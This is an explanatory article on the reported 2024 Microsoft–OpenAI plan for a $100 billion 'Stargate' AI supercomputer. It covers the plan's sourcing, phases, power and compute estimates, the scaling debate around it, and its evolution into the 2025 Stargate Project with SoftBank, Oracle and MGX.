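# The reported $100 billion Microsoft–OpenAI "Stargate" supercomputer plan of 2024

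## What The Information reported in March 2024

Stargate was OpenAI's internal name for an AI supercomputer that the company and its main backer, Microsoft, discussed building in the United States by about 2028, at a cost of as much as $100 billion. The Information, a technology news site, reported the talks on 29 March 2024. It described Stargate as the last of five phases in a longer buildout plan, which neither company ever announced. In January 2025, OpenAI used the name again for the Stargate Project, a separate venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX.

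Microsoft (2025) says its partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2019. Microsoft invested about $13 billion in the company through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). When The Information's report came out, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI depended on Microsoft's data centers to build and run its models.

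Some of that equipment was AI supercomputers, which network many thousands of AI chips so that they can work on one job. That job is typically a training run, the computation that produces a model. In 2020 Microsoft disclosed that it had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 graphics cards, or GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to build ‘Stargate’ supercomputer with millions of chips for OpenAI* (2024) recounts that Microsoft later enlarged the system to tens of thousands of Nvidia's A100 chips. Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie said the cost was "probably larger" than several hundred million dollars.

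OpenAI expected to need far more computing power. Its planning relied on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve as developers train them with more computing and data. Chris Malone, OpenAI's head of data centers, expressed "a very strong conviction about scaling laws" in *Building OpenAI's Stargate* (2025), a feature in the data center trade publication DCD. If the tendency held, each generation of models would need a bigger supercomputer than the last.

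### The sourcing

Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati wrote "Microsoft and OpenAI Plot $100 Billion Stargate AI Supercomputer" for The Information. Its two free opening paragraphs contain the central claims. Three people involved in private conversations about the proposal told the reporters that executives at both companies were drawing up plans for a data center project that would include a supercomputer with "millions of specialized server chips" for OpenAI. The $100 billion figure came from one person who had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the project and another who had seen some of Microsoft's initial cost estimates. It is unclear whether these two were among the three. Microsoft would "likely" pay, and executives pictured Stargate as the biggest of a series of installations over the next six years.

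The rest of the article requires a subscription, and most readers know it through other outlets' summaries. The details about the phases, the dates after 2024, the power figure and the engineering questions come from those summaries, apart from a few phrases they quote directly from the article. Because the summaries all drew on the same article, their agreement doesn't confirm the facts, but both their agreement and their disagreements help establish what the article said.

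### The five phases

Altman and Microsoft employees had divided the supercomputers into five phases and were in the middle of the third, according to the first version of a Reuters story, which NDTV republished. DCD published the fullest summary of the phases still to come, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly plan to build a $100 billion AI supercomputer* gives the same main dates and sums.

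| Phase | Timing | Site | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Before March 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 3 | Under way in March 2024 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 4 | Launch around 2026 | Possibly Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | About $10 billion with chips | Not reported |
| 5 (Stargate) | Launch as early as 2028, expansion to 2030 | United States, location undecided | As much as $100 billion | Up to 5 GW (total facility power) |

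Wisconsin is the least certain detail of phase 4. DCD named Mount Pleasant as the planned site and reported that Microsoft had just won approval for a $1 billion expansion of its campus there, which could grow to support a $10 billion supercomputer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly planning $100 billion datacenter project* was more tentative, saying the companies "may be looking to start" there.

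The dates for Stargate also changed as other outlets retold the story. DCD and The Decoder both describe a launch in 2028 followed by two years of expansion. Bisnow's *Microsoft And OpenAI May Build $100B Supercomputer Campus* instead describes a campus that could take up to two years to build, for delivery in 2028. The earlier summaries fit better with a six-year plan starting in 2024.

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, the usual measure of a large data center's size. It is roughly the demand of nearly a million homes, and until recently the big cloud companies' data centers topped out at a few hundred megawatts, according to Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI plans to build 5 giant U.S. ‘Stargate’ datacenters*. The 5 GW figure describes what the whole campus might need once complete, so it is best read as total facility power, including cooling, rather than the power used by the computing equipment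 alone. Tom's Hardware quotes a looser phrase from the original report, "at least several gigawatts", and The Decoder reports both, with 5 GW as the upper limit toward the end of the expansion. All US data centers used 19 GW in 2023, by Bisnow's figures, so a 5 GW Stargate would have drawn more than a quarter as much. The journalist Karen Hao, interviewed in Oman Observer's *Karen explores AI’s role in modern imperialism* (2025), said OpenAI had drafted plans for 5,000-megawatt supercomputers and compared their power demand with the average demand of New York City.

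### $100 billion, $115 billion and "100 times"

Retellings of the 2024 plan often confuse two totals. The $100 billion figure is the estimate for Stargate, while "in excess of $115 billion" covers more than Stargate. Reuters first applied the larger figure to the "proposed efforts", in the plural, and DCD and TechSpot applied it to all the upcoming projects together. Tom's Hardware, however, gave it as the price of Stargate, and Bisnow wrote of a "$115B" campus under a headline that put the campus at $100 billion.

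The wider reading is almost certainly right, because Stargate at $100 billion and phase 4 at $10 billion make $110 billion, nearly the full total. None of the summaries accounts for the remaining $5 billion or so, which could be for the unfinished part of phase 3.

The Information reported that the larger total, $115 billion, was more than three times Microsoft's 2023 capital expenditure (spending on lasting assets such as buildings and servers). Kahn (2024), in *Is Microsoft’s $100 billion ‘Stargate’ OpenAI supercomputer AI’s ‘Star Wars’ moment?*, made the same comparison for the $100 billion alone and added that this was twice what Microsoft was on pace to spend in 2024. That implies about $50 billion a year, which matches DCD's figure. Spread evenly over the plan's six years, however, $115 billion comes to about $19 billion a year, well under half of Microsoft's spending rate at the time.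 The sum was extraordinary for one customer's supercomputers, but Microsoft could plausibly have afforded it.

The Information wrote that Stargate would be 100 times more costly than "some of today's biggest data centers", which implies that those cost about $1 billion each. The comparison depends heavily on whether that price includes chips, which made up much of the cost of phases 4 and 5. Kahn put Microsoft's new data center in Wisconsin at $1 billion, or perhaps $10 billion once filled with Nvidia chips, and concluded that Stargate would cost 10 to 100 times as much as any data center Microsoft had on its books. The lower multiple is fairer if the $1 billion leaves out the chips, since the $100 billion includes them.

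The reported "millions" of chips can also be roughly checked against the $100 billion cost. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that month that the company's newest chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). At those prices, $100 billion would buy 2.5 to 3.3 million chips, with nothing left for buildings, networking or power. The number of chips could therefore have been only in the low millions, unless Microsoft could get them for less, for instance by designing its own.

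Microsoft eventually spent on this scale, though not on a single machine. In 2026, GeekWire reported court testimony that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including investment commitments, infrastructure and hosting, was "upwards of $100 billion".

### What the companies had not decided

DCD described the project as still in its early stages. Microsoft had not chosen a location or decided whether Stargate would occupy a single building or "multiple datacenters in close proximity", a phrase Tom's Hardware quotes from the original report. Distance matters because chips that share a training run must constantly exchange results. OpenAI's director of physical infrastructure, Keith Heyde, later told DCD that the best size for a training site was between 1 and 2 GW (he did not specify total facility or IT power), because in larger sites some racks are too far from others. By that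 standard, a single 5 GW campus would have been too big to work well as one cluster, although Heyde added that several campuses could share a training run if they had enough bandwidth between them.

Packing the chips more tightly shortens those distances, and the designs called for putting "many more GPUs into a single rack than Microsoft is used to". A rack is the cabinet that holds the servers. More chips in each rack means more heat in the same space, and according to DCD, the proposed racks were denser than Microsoft could support and produced more heat than it could remove. The companies would have had to devise new cooling before building the machine.

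OpenAI also wanted to link the chips with Ethernet, a common networking standard that many firms supply. Microsoft's existing supercomputers used InfiniBand, which Nvidia sells. Tom's Hardware took the preference for Ethernet as a possible sign that the partners hoped to rely less on Nvidia. The open choice of chips also suggests this. DCD listed Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft's own designs as candidates, and Reuters reported that the system would accept chips from different suppliers.

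Electricity was perhaps the hardest problem. The companies had considered alternative sources, including nuclear power. Microsoft had discussed bidding for a data center site next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but Amazon bought the site. Bisnow gives the plant's capacity as 2.5 GW, which would have met half of Stargate's eventual need.

### The condition on OpenAI

Microsoft had also not committed to phase 5. The Decoder, citing one of The Information's sources, wrote that the decision would depend in part on whether OpenAI could significantly improve its AI and "truly achieve some sort of 'superintelligence'". OpenAI might have met the first condition with its next model, which it expected to release by early 2025 according to Reuters, some three years before Stargate's launch date. The second was much harder to meet, since superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people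 at nearly all intellectual work, and no one could have scheduled a construction decision around achieving it.

Reuters, DCD and Tom's Hardware summarized the same article and mentioned no condition. It would be odd for all three to omit a demand for superintelligence. The demand would also have made poor commercial sense. As Kahn pointed out, Microsoft's contract entitled it to sell OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most cognitive tasks as well as a person. Under a superintelligence condition, Microsoft would have released its money just as it stood to lose the right to sell the technology. The milder version of the condition, a large improvement in the models, is much easier to believe, though it also comes from a single person.

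Microsoft had some reason to ask for proof. In 2023 OpenAI abandoned a model code-named Arrakis, which it had hoped would show Microsoft how quickly it could produce one large model after another, according to Victor and Holmes in *OpenAI Dropped Work on New ‘Arrakis’ AI Model in Rare Setback*.

OpenAI had uses in mind for the extra servers beyond ever-larger training runs. According to The Decoder, some of its executives believed its existing models could generate synthetic data (training material written by AI), which the company could use to make better models.

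### Microsoft's reply, and what later reporting added

Frank Shaw, Microsoft's chief communications officer, told The Information that the company was "always planning for the next generation of infrastructure innovations" needed to advance AI. A Microsoft spokesperson emailed Reuters the same sentence, which neither confirmed nor denied the Stargate plan. Companies often answer questions about unannounced projects this way, so the lack of a denial is weak evidence that the plan was real. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters.

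The case for the report therefore rested on its anonymous sources. People who take part in talks are well placed to know that they are happening and which dates and sums have come up, but they cannot show that either company would go through with the project. The "initial cost estimates" were also bound to change, since the machine had no site, chosen chips or cooling design. Readers in 2024 could reasonably conclude that Microsoft and OpenAI were seriously discussing a supercomputer of about this size, but not that they had committed to building it.

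In January 2025, days after the announcement of the Stargate Project, Gardizy and Efrati returned to the subject with Aaron Holmes in "Behind the OpenAI-Oracle Pact, an Elon Musk Threat Loomed", also for The Information. The article, in a passage quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler in *From 'Space Balls' to 'Stargate'*, traces the plan to 2023, when the success of ChatGPT led the two companies to plot ever-bigger supercomputers. Microsoft employees called the largest one Mercury, while OpenAI's staff called it Stargate, after the 1994 film about a device for instant travel between solar systems. Multiple people at both companies involved in the talks said they had discussed having such a facility by around 2030, which is closer to the end of the reported expansion than to the 2028 launch date.

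According to the same passage, Microsoft meant to build smaller facilities for OpenAI first, in Wisconsin and Georgia. Outsiders can check this part against Microsoft's own publications. Microsoft announced a data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, in May 2024 and had it fully running by June 2026, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes linked sites in the two states that serve OpenAI among others.

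Two of the three reporters on the follow-up had also written the original, so the follow-up was not an independent check on the larger claims. DCD's November 2025 feature is closer to an independent check because it drew on months of conversations with OpenAI staff. According to DCD, Stargate started as a thought experiment about a single data center with as much capacity as the entire Virginia market, the largest in the world. DCD also reported that the proposal to Microsoft was for $100 billion and 5 GW (again apparently total facility power), and that the talks collapsed in 2024.

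## What the plan implied about AI scaling, and the arguments over it

Under the 2024 plan, Phase 4 was to cost about $10 billion around 2026 and Stargate as much as $100 billion around 2028, a tenfold rise in two years. According to *AI Supercomputers*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, the hardware costs of the leading machines grew 1.9 times a year from 2019, or about 3.6 times in two years. Microsoft and OpenAI had little reason to discuss spending so far above that trend unless they expected much bigger models to be much better. Critics doubted both that they would be and that better models would earn the money back.

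### From 5 GW to a training run

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The press summaries don't give a FLOP figure for Stargate, but the reported power allows an estimate. The standard chip for training large models in early 2024 was Nvidia's H100, which draws 700 W. *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 1.4 kW per H100, including its share of cooling, networking and storage. At that rate, a 5 GW facility would run about 3.6 million H100s, consistent with the "millions" of chips reported.

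Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. In practice chips spend much of a run waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed, and that the run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

3.57 million chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the report came out, took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, as estimated in Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. The Stargate run would have been some 600 times bigger. A rough check gives a similar figure for GPT-4. The essay *Slowdown After 2028* puts its training at about 24,000 A100 chips with a combined peak of 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, which comes to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same 40% of peak over 100 days.

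A new campus in 2028, however, would have used newer chips than the H100. Epoch AI found that chips' computing speed per watt had risen about 1.28 times a year since 2010, enough for a fourfold gain by 2030. It expected developers to double that gain by calculating with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, and to run training about three times as long. Together these changes multiply the result by 24, but only a factor of four comes from more efficient chip designs. Epoch AI also assumed a higher power demand of 1.7 kW per H100, which lowers the starting figure to about 1.0 × 10²⁸. Multiplying that by 24 gives 2.4 × 10²⁹, close to Epoch AI's figure of 2 × 10²⁹ for a 5 GW Stargate in 2030, which is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

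Other considerations lower the estimate. AI companies split their power about equally between training, experiments and inference (running finished models for users), according to Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*. If Stargate had followed that split, a single 100-day training run on H100s would have used a third of the site's power and about 200 times as much compute as GPT-4's training. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that the time needed to move data around the machine starts to limit training at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is just above the H100 example using the whole site and well below the 2030 figure, though developers might overcome the limit by processing more data in parallel.

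### Two projections that drew on the report

Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024, a little over two months after The Information's article. He started with the cluster that trained GPT-4 and projected that the computing power used to train the largest models would keep growing tenfold every two years. He counted chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity.

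| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-4) | About 10,000 | About $500 million | About 10 MW |
| 2024 | About 100,000 | Billions | About 100 MW |
| 2026 | About 1 million | Tens of billions | About 1 GW |
| 2028 | About 10 million | Hundreds of billions | About 10 GW |
| 2030 | About 100 million | Over $1 trillion | About 100 GW |

For the power column, he assumed 1 kW per H100-equivalent, less than the SemiAnalysis figure he cited, to allow for some gains in efficiency. He offered the rumored Microsoft–OpenAI cluster as a sign that the curve "appears to be happening". The cluster fits the curve only loosely, since Stargate's $100 billion is at the bottom of his range for 2028 and its 5 GW is half of what he expected for that year. The companies reportedly planned to reach 5 GW toward 2030, by which time his table has a cluster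 using 20 times as much power.

Aschenbrenner thought a $100 billion cluster, or a smaller one, would probably be enough for AGI. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026. The largest cloud and internet companies alone will probably spend more than $700 billion on data centers, chips and other infrastructure this year (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*), so Aschenbrenner's figure looks low if anything. His revenue forecast was more optimistic. Extrapolating from OpenAI's growth, he predicted that a company such as Google or Microsoft would reach $100 billion a year in annualized AI revenue by mid-2026. A Financial Times story quoted by the programmer Simon Willison put Anthropic at $65 billion in July 2026 and OpenAI at just over $40 billion, so the two leading developers reached that level only in combination.

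In August 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow, assuming runs lasted two to nine months.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across a US network of sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
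| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (steps that must happen in sequence) | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030, and that power would run short first, then chips. It mostly set aside the question of whether anyone would pay the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

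Neither projection independently supports the 2024 plan. Aschenbrenner used the news of Stargate as evidence for his trend, and Epoch AI took the 5 GW upper end of its single-campus range from press reports of what OpenAI, Microsoft and Altman were pursuing. Citing these projections to show that Stargate was realistic is therefore partly circular, because they rely in part on The Information's article.

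Epoch AI has since reaffirmed its view in *AI in 2030*, which argues that computing, investment, data, hardware and energy will likely keep growing until 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, chips or power run short, or AI starts to automate its own development. Epoch AI's newer chip data are a little less encouraging for the fourfold trend. *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the biggest training runs grow fourfold a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5-fold, each record run takes a larger share of the world's chips, which can't last indefinitely. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, around when developers run out of natural text to train on.

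### Could one site get 5 GW?

In 2024 the chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said that the United States had sites for a 1 GW data center but that finding one for 5 GW would be a challenge. Epoch AI, which reported the remark, noted that the nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, the country's largest data center hub, shared about 5 GW of peak capacity. It added that even aluminum smelters, among the largest industrial users of electricity, rarely need much more than 1 GW. DCD described Stargate as a thought experiment about one data center as big as the whole Virginia market, which may explain where the 5 GW figure came from.

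Building beside a power plant would avoid some of the strain on the grid, but was unlikely to supply 5 GW. At least 27 US plants had more than 2.5 GW of capacity, but most of it was probably already sold under long-term contracts. When Amazon sought 960 MW from the Pennsylvania nuclear plant next to its new campus, two utilities tried to limit it to 300 MW, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of the grid's costs. Building a new plant would also be slow, since the most recent US plants above 3 GW took around five years to build.

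Aschenbrenner considered the obstacles "entirely self-made" and blamed permitting rules and the technology companies' own climate commitments. He calculated that even a 10 GW cluster would use only a few percent of US natural gas production, and he put the construction time for efficient gas plants at about two years. Epoch AI was more cautious and allowed three to five years for a large expansion of gas or solar power. On that timetable, Microsoft would have had to commit to the power supply almost at once to launch in 2028, and in March 2024 it had not yet picked a state. Several gigawatts by 2030 was a reasonable hope, but a 5 GW campus in 2028 would have needed nearly everything to go right.

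### What the critics and rivals argued

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models (LLMs), responded on the day of the report. In *The Second Worst $100B Investment in The History of AI?*, he wrote that the worst was driverless cars, which had absorbed more than $100 billion for little return. The cars had failed in rare, unexpected situations, and he expected LLMs of any size to fail at reasoning and planning in such situations too. "A $100B LLM is still an LLM," he wrote. He also argued that on many tasks a $100 billion model might be only slightly better than a $1 billion one yet cost far more to run, and that most customers would not pay the difference. He suspected that the planners were counting on $100 billion to produce AGI and on customers to pay any price for it, and he doubted both. He added that the project might even delay AGI by drawing talent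 away from other approaches.

Marcus conflated the price of the machine with the price of a model. Jack Clark, head of policy at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, had estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million on the latest chips, Kahn reported in the newsletter that discussed Stargate. At that rate, the 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP run calculated above would cost about $8.6 billion. The rest of the $100 billion would have gone toward years of other runs, experiments and service to customers, so no single model had to earn back the whole sum.

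Clark was more interested in the effect on the industry. Businesses that need huge amounts of capital, such as mining and oil, tend to end up with a few dominant companies and heavy regulation, and he saw AI heading the same way. Regulators had already begun to base rules on the size of training runs. The European Union's AI Act presumed that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP posed a systemic risk, and a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. The example run would be 120 times the American threshold.

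Kahn compared Stargate to the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that President Reagan announced in 1983. The United States never built it, but many analysts believe its price helped persuade Soviet leaders that they could not keep up. Stargate might discourage rival companies in the same way. Amazon, with profit margins of 8% against Microsoft's 35%, might decline to match a $100 billion data center, let alone a $200 billion successor. China might stop trying to match American spending and instead look for cheaper algorithms, develop different chips or steal American models. Kahn added that because Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, the company needed a model good enough to repay the investment without counting as AGI.

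Kahn had asked about rivals, and Google intended to keep competing. Asked about Stargate at the TED conference in April 2024, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google would invest more than that over time. This was a much easier promise than one $100 billion machine, because it covered the company's total spending over an unstated period. Amazon kept competing too, and by 2026 Ma counted it among the companies behind the $700 billion. Kahn's view of China held up better. By December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had nearly equaled GPT-4o, scoring 94.1 against 95.5 in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*. Price had not shut China out, and the gap in results had become much smaller than the gap in spending that Kahn imagined.

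### Did scaling work?

Marcus's technical prediction has fared badly. The most direct evidence is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which its chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

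On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. This rise accompanied a very large change in what the models could do, above all in reasoning, though it may look like the slight improvement Marcus expected.

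The pace has also picked up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss across the 13 models fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artifact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports his concern skeptically, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text. That text came from OpenAI's own code, so the curve may look different for other kinds of writing.

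It is harder to say how much of this is due to scale. OpenAI's chart plots loss against time, but a test of scaling requires plotting it against the FLOP used in training, as Raschka would have preferred. Better data can lower the loss without a bigger machine. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found in small experiments that improvements in public datasets between 2019 and 2025 made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for improvements in the models themselves. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw plausibly suggests that the jump in 2026 came about because OpenAI fixed a problem that had kept it from scaling up pretraining for two years, then applied the research accumulated in that time and used computing power that was already available. If so, scale was one of several causes.

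The flat stretch before 2026 is the best evidence for Marcus's side. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Models improved in those years mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers, and the reasoning models it produced. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and credited reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models too, but noted that loss doesn't reflect this later training. In 2024 it would have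 been a mistake to expect all further progress to come from a bigger pretraining run, but it was a worse mistake to expect LLMs to stay poor at reasoning.

### Does it pay?

Customers have paid far more for AI than Marcus expected. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May 2026 to $65 billion in July, and 6,000 of its customers spend at least $100,000 a year, according to figures Willison quotes. The company expected a profitable third quarter, using the same method by which it had declared the second quarter profitable. But the headline of the Financial Times story with those figures was about Anthropic's best model struggling to attract users while cheaper tools thrived. That is close to what Marcus predicted in 2024: people will pay for a good model, but many won't pay extra for the best one.

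His argument has since moved in that direction. In a June 2026 Financial Times op-ed, reported by Ma, Marcus still held that enormous spending had failed to rid LLMs of errors, but he put more weight on competition. Since all the companies are building much the same product, none can charge much for it, and they face price wars while their running costs are high. More American companies are turning to cheap Chinese models, and even Microsoft has considered offering DeepSeek in one of its products. He expects AI companies to end up like airlines, with thin margins, strong competition and dependence on equipment that others make.

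Better models do not resolve this objection. Air travel works and people pay for it, yet airlines have trouble making money. The objection applies more strongly to the owner of the machines than to a developer that rents them. Under the 2024 plan, Microsoft would have been the owner, with perhaps $100 billion invested in a campus whose chips would have lost value each time Nvidia released better ones.

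## How the plan gave way to the 2025 Stargate Project

Microsoft never made that investment. Its talks with OpenAI about Stargate failed in 2024, and OpenAI turned to other companies to build and pay for its data centers. Accounts of the talks come mostly from journalists' anonymous sources. The later deals are better documented because the companies published many of the terms.

### Why the talks with Microsoft failed

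In late 2023, Altman was negotiating with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, over $100 billion of new data centers when OpenAI's board unexpectedly fired him. The board reinstated him five days later. According to a New York Times article by Cecilia Kang and Cade Metz, quoted in Siegler's *The $500B Phone Call*, the episode "spooked" Nadella, and he decided not to put money into Stargate. The article cites two people familiar with the negotiations.

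Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 may well have made Nadella warier, but it can't fully explain why the plan gave way, because the two companies were reportedly still drawing up plans in March 2024.

According to DCD, Microsoft was increasingly cautious about spending so much on a growing rival in an unproven sector, and OpenAI was frustrated at how slowly Microsoft built. The Information also reported that, as 2024 ended, Altman wasn't getting enough server capacity from Microsoft to stay ahead of his competitors. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that doubts an investment has good reason to go slowly. Siegler suggests a further reason for doubt, which is that whoever pays for the strongest model may not keep its advantage for long. Rivals can catch up at a fraction of the cost through distillation, in which a cheaper model learns from the output of a stronger one.

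Sworn testimony from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business, gives some support to the explanation from Microsoft's side. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams, GeekWire reported. He said Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email, he had written that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. He was talking about Microsoft's earlier investments, but a $100 billion machine would have deepened the same dependence.

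At the trial, Michael Wetter, a Microsoft deals executive, testified that the company had made about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership through March 2025, according to GeekWire. A broader count by The Information, which includes server rentals and sales of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, exceeded $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. Both sums are far below the $100 billion that Microsoft had spent on the partnership by June 2026. Wetter said many of those costs came before any revenue because Microsoft had to build the infrastructure first, according to *Microsoft spent over $100 billion on OpenAI partnership* (Metz, Ford and Mekelburg, 2026). But Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion by October 2025, so the partnership was not necessarily a bad investment, despite the company's caution about the spending.

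The trial produced no known direct evidence about the 2024 plan. The testimony that GeekWire reported from Nadella, Wetter and Microsoft's chief technology officer doesn't mention it. GeekWire's account of more than 200 court documents goes from Altman's return in November 2023 to OpenAI's restructuring in December 2024 without mentioning Stargate. This hardly counts against the plan, because Musk's side had selected the exhibits to support claims about OpenAI's nonprofit mission. *Musk v. Altman* (Chaedrol's Washington Horizon, 2026) mentions a "Stargate cameo" during Musk's testimony, but Musk took no part in the Microsoft talks and could not have confirmed them first-hand. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

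One set of exhibits describes a similar earlier disagreement. In 2017 OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers from Microsoft to train an AI system for the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft cloud executive told Nadella that the cost made the deal "a non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google.

### How OpenAI got the Abilene site

In 2024 OpenAI found an alternative in Abilene, Texas. The developer Lancium owned the land and leased it to Crusoe. Both companies had moved from cryptocurrency mining to AI. According to DCD, Crusoe initially planned to build 200 MW of data centers for Oracle, which would rent the computing power to a customer.

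That customer was going to be xAI. The Information's follow-up article, which Siegler quotes, gives the project's code name as Ludicrous, a reference to the film *Spaceballs*. But Musk decided to build his own data center in Memphis instead. Siegler attributes this to impatience, since Oracle's site would not be ready until mid-2025 and xAI built the Memphis facility in 122 days. Reports differed on how complete that facility was. Three people who worked on the Abilene deal told The Information that Altman "pounced" when Musk left. From June 2024, Oracle and Crusoe developed the site for OpenAI.

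OpenAI could not rent the site directly from Oracle because Microsoft was still its exclusive cloud provider. The companies got around this by having Oracle lease the 200 MW to Microsoft, which would supply it to OpenAI. They announced the arrangement that June, describing it as a way to "extend" Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, into Oracle's data centers. Meyer (2025), in *Elon Musk fumes as Trump's Stargate AI announcement elevates arch-rival Sam Altman*, notes that OpenAI's models needed more specialized chips than Microsoft was apparently willing or able to provide.

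DCD understands that the companies removed Microsoft as go-between when Abilene became part of the Stargate Project, leaving OpenAI to deal with Oracle directly. OpenAI and Oracle have not published their lease, but a change in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, announced in January 2025, made a direct deal possible.

Siegler puts Oracle's original Abilene project at $10 billion, about the reported cost of phase 4 in the 2024 plan. Altman wanted to turn it into the $100 billion project he had discussed with Microsoft. That would probably have required foreign money, which worried the Biden administration. So he waited and built relationships with MGX and Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank.

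### The announcement of January 2025

President Trump announced the Stargate Project at the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, alongside Altman, Son and Oracle's Larry Ellison. Kang and Metz report in *How Altman sidestepped Musk to win over President Trump* that the project had been in the works for months and that the partners timed the announcement to let Trump take the credit. DCD understands that executives at Crusoe, a company at the center of the project, were at a conference in Hawaii that month and were as surprised as everyone else to learn that it was going ahead.

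OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion "immediately". *What is the 'Stargate' AI project?* (Nolan, 2025) explains that the money was to be private and that the $500 billion included the first $100 billion. The initial equity investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank was responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, with Masayoshi Son as chairman. Microsoft was named only as a technology partner, in a group that also included Nvidia, Oracle, OpenAI and the chip designer Arm.

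On the same day, Microsoft published its own statement about the contract. Microsoft had exchanged its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity for a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its new computing needs first but could go to another provider if Microsoft didn't meet them. Microsoft kept its access to OpenAI's technology and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the interface other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their software.

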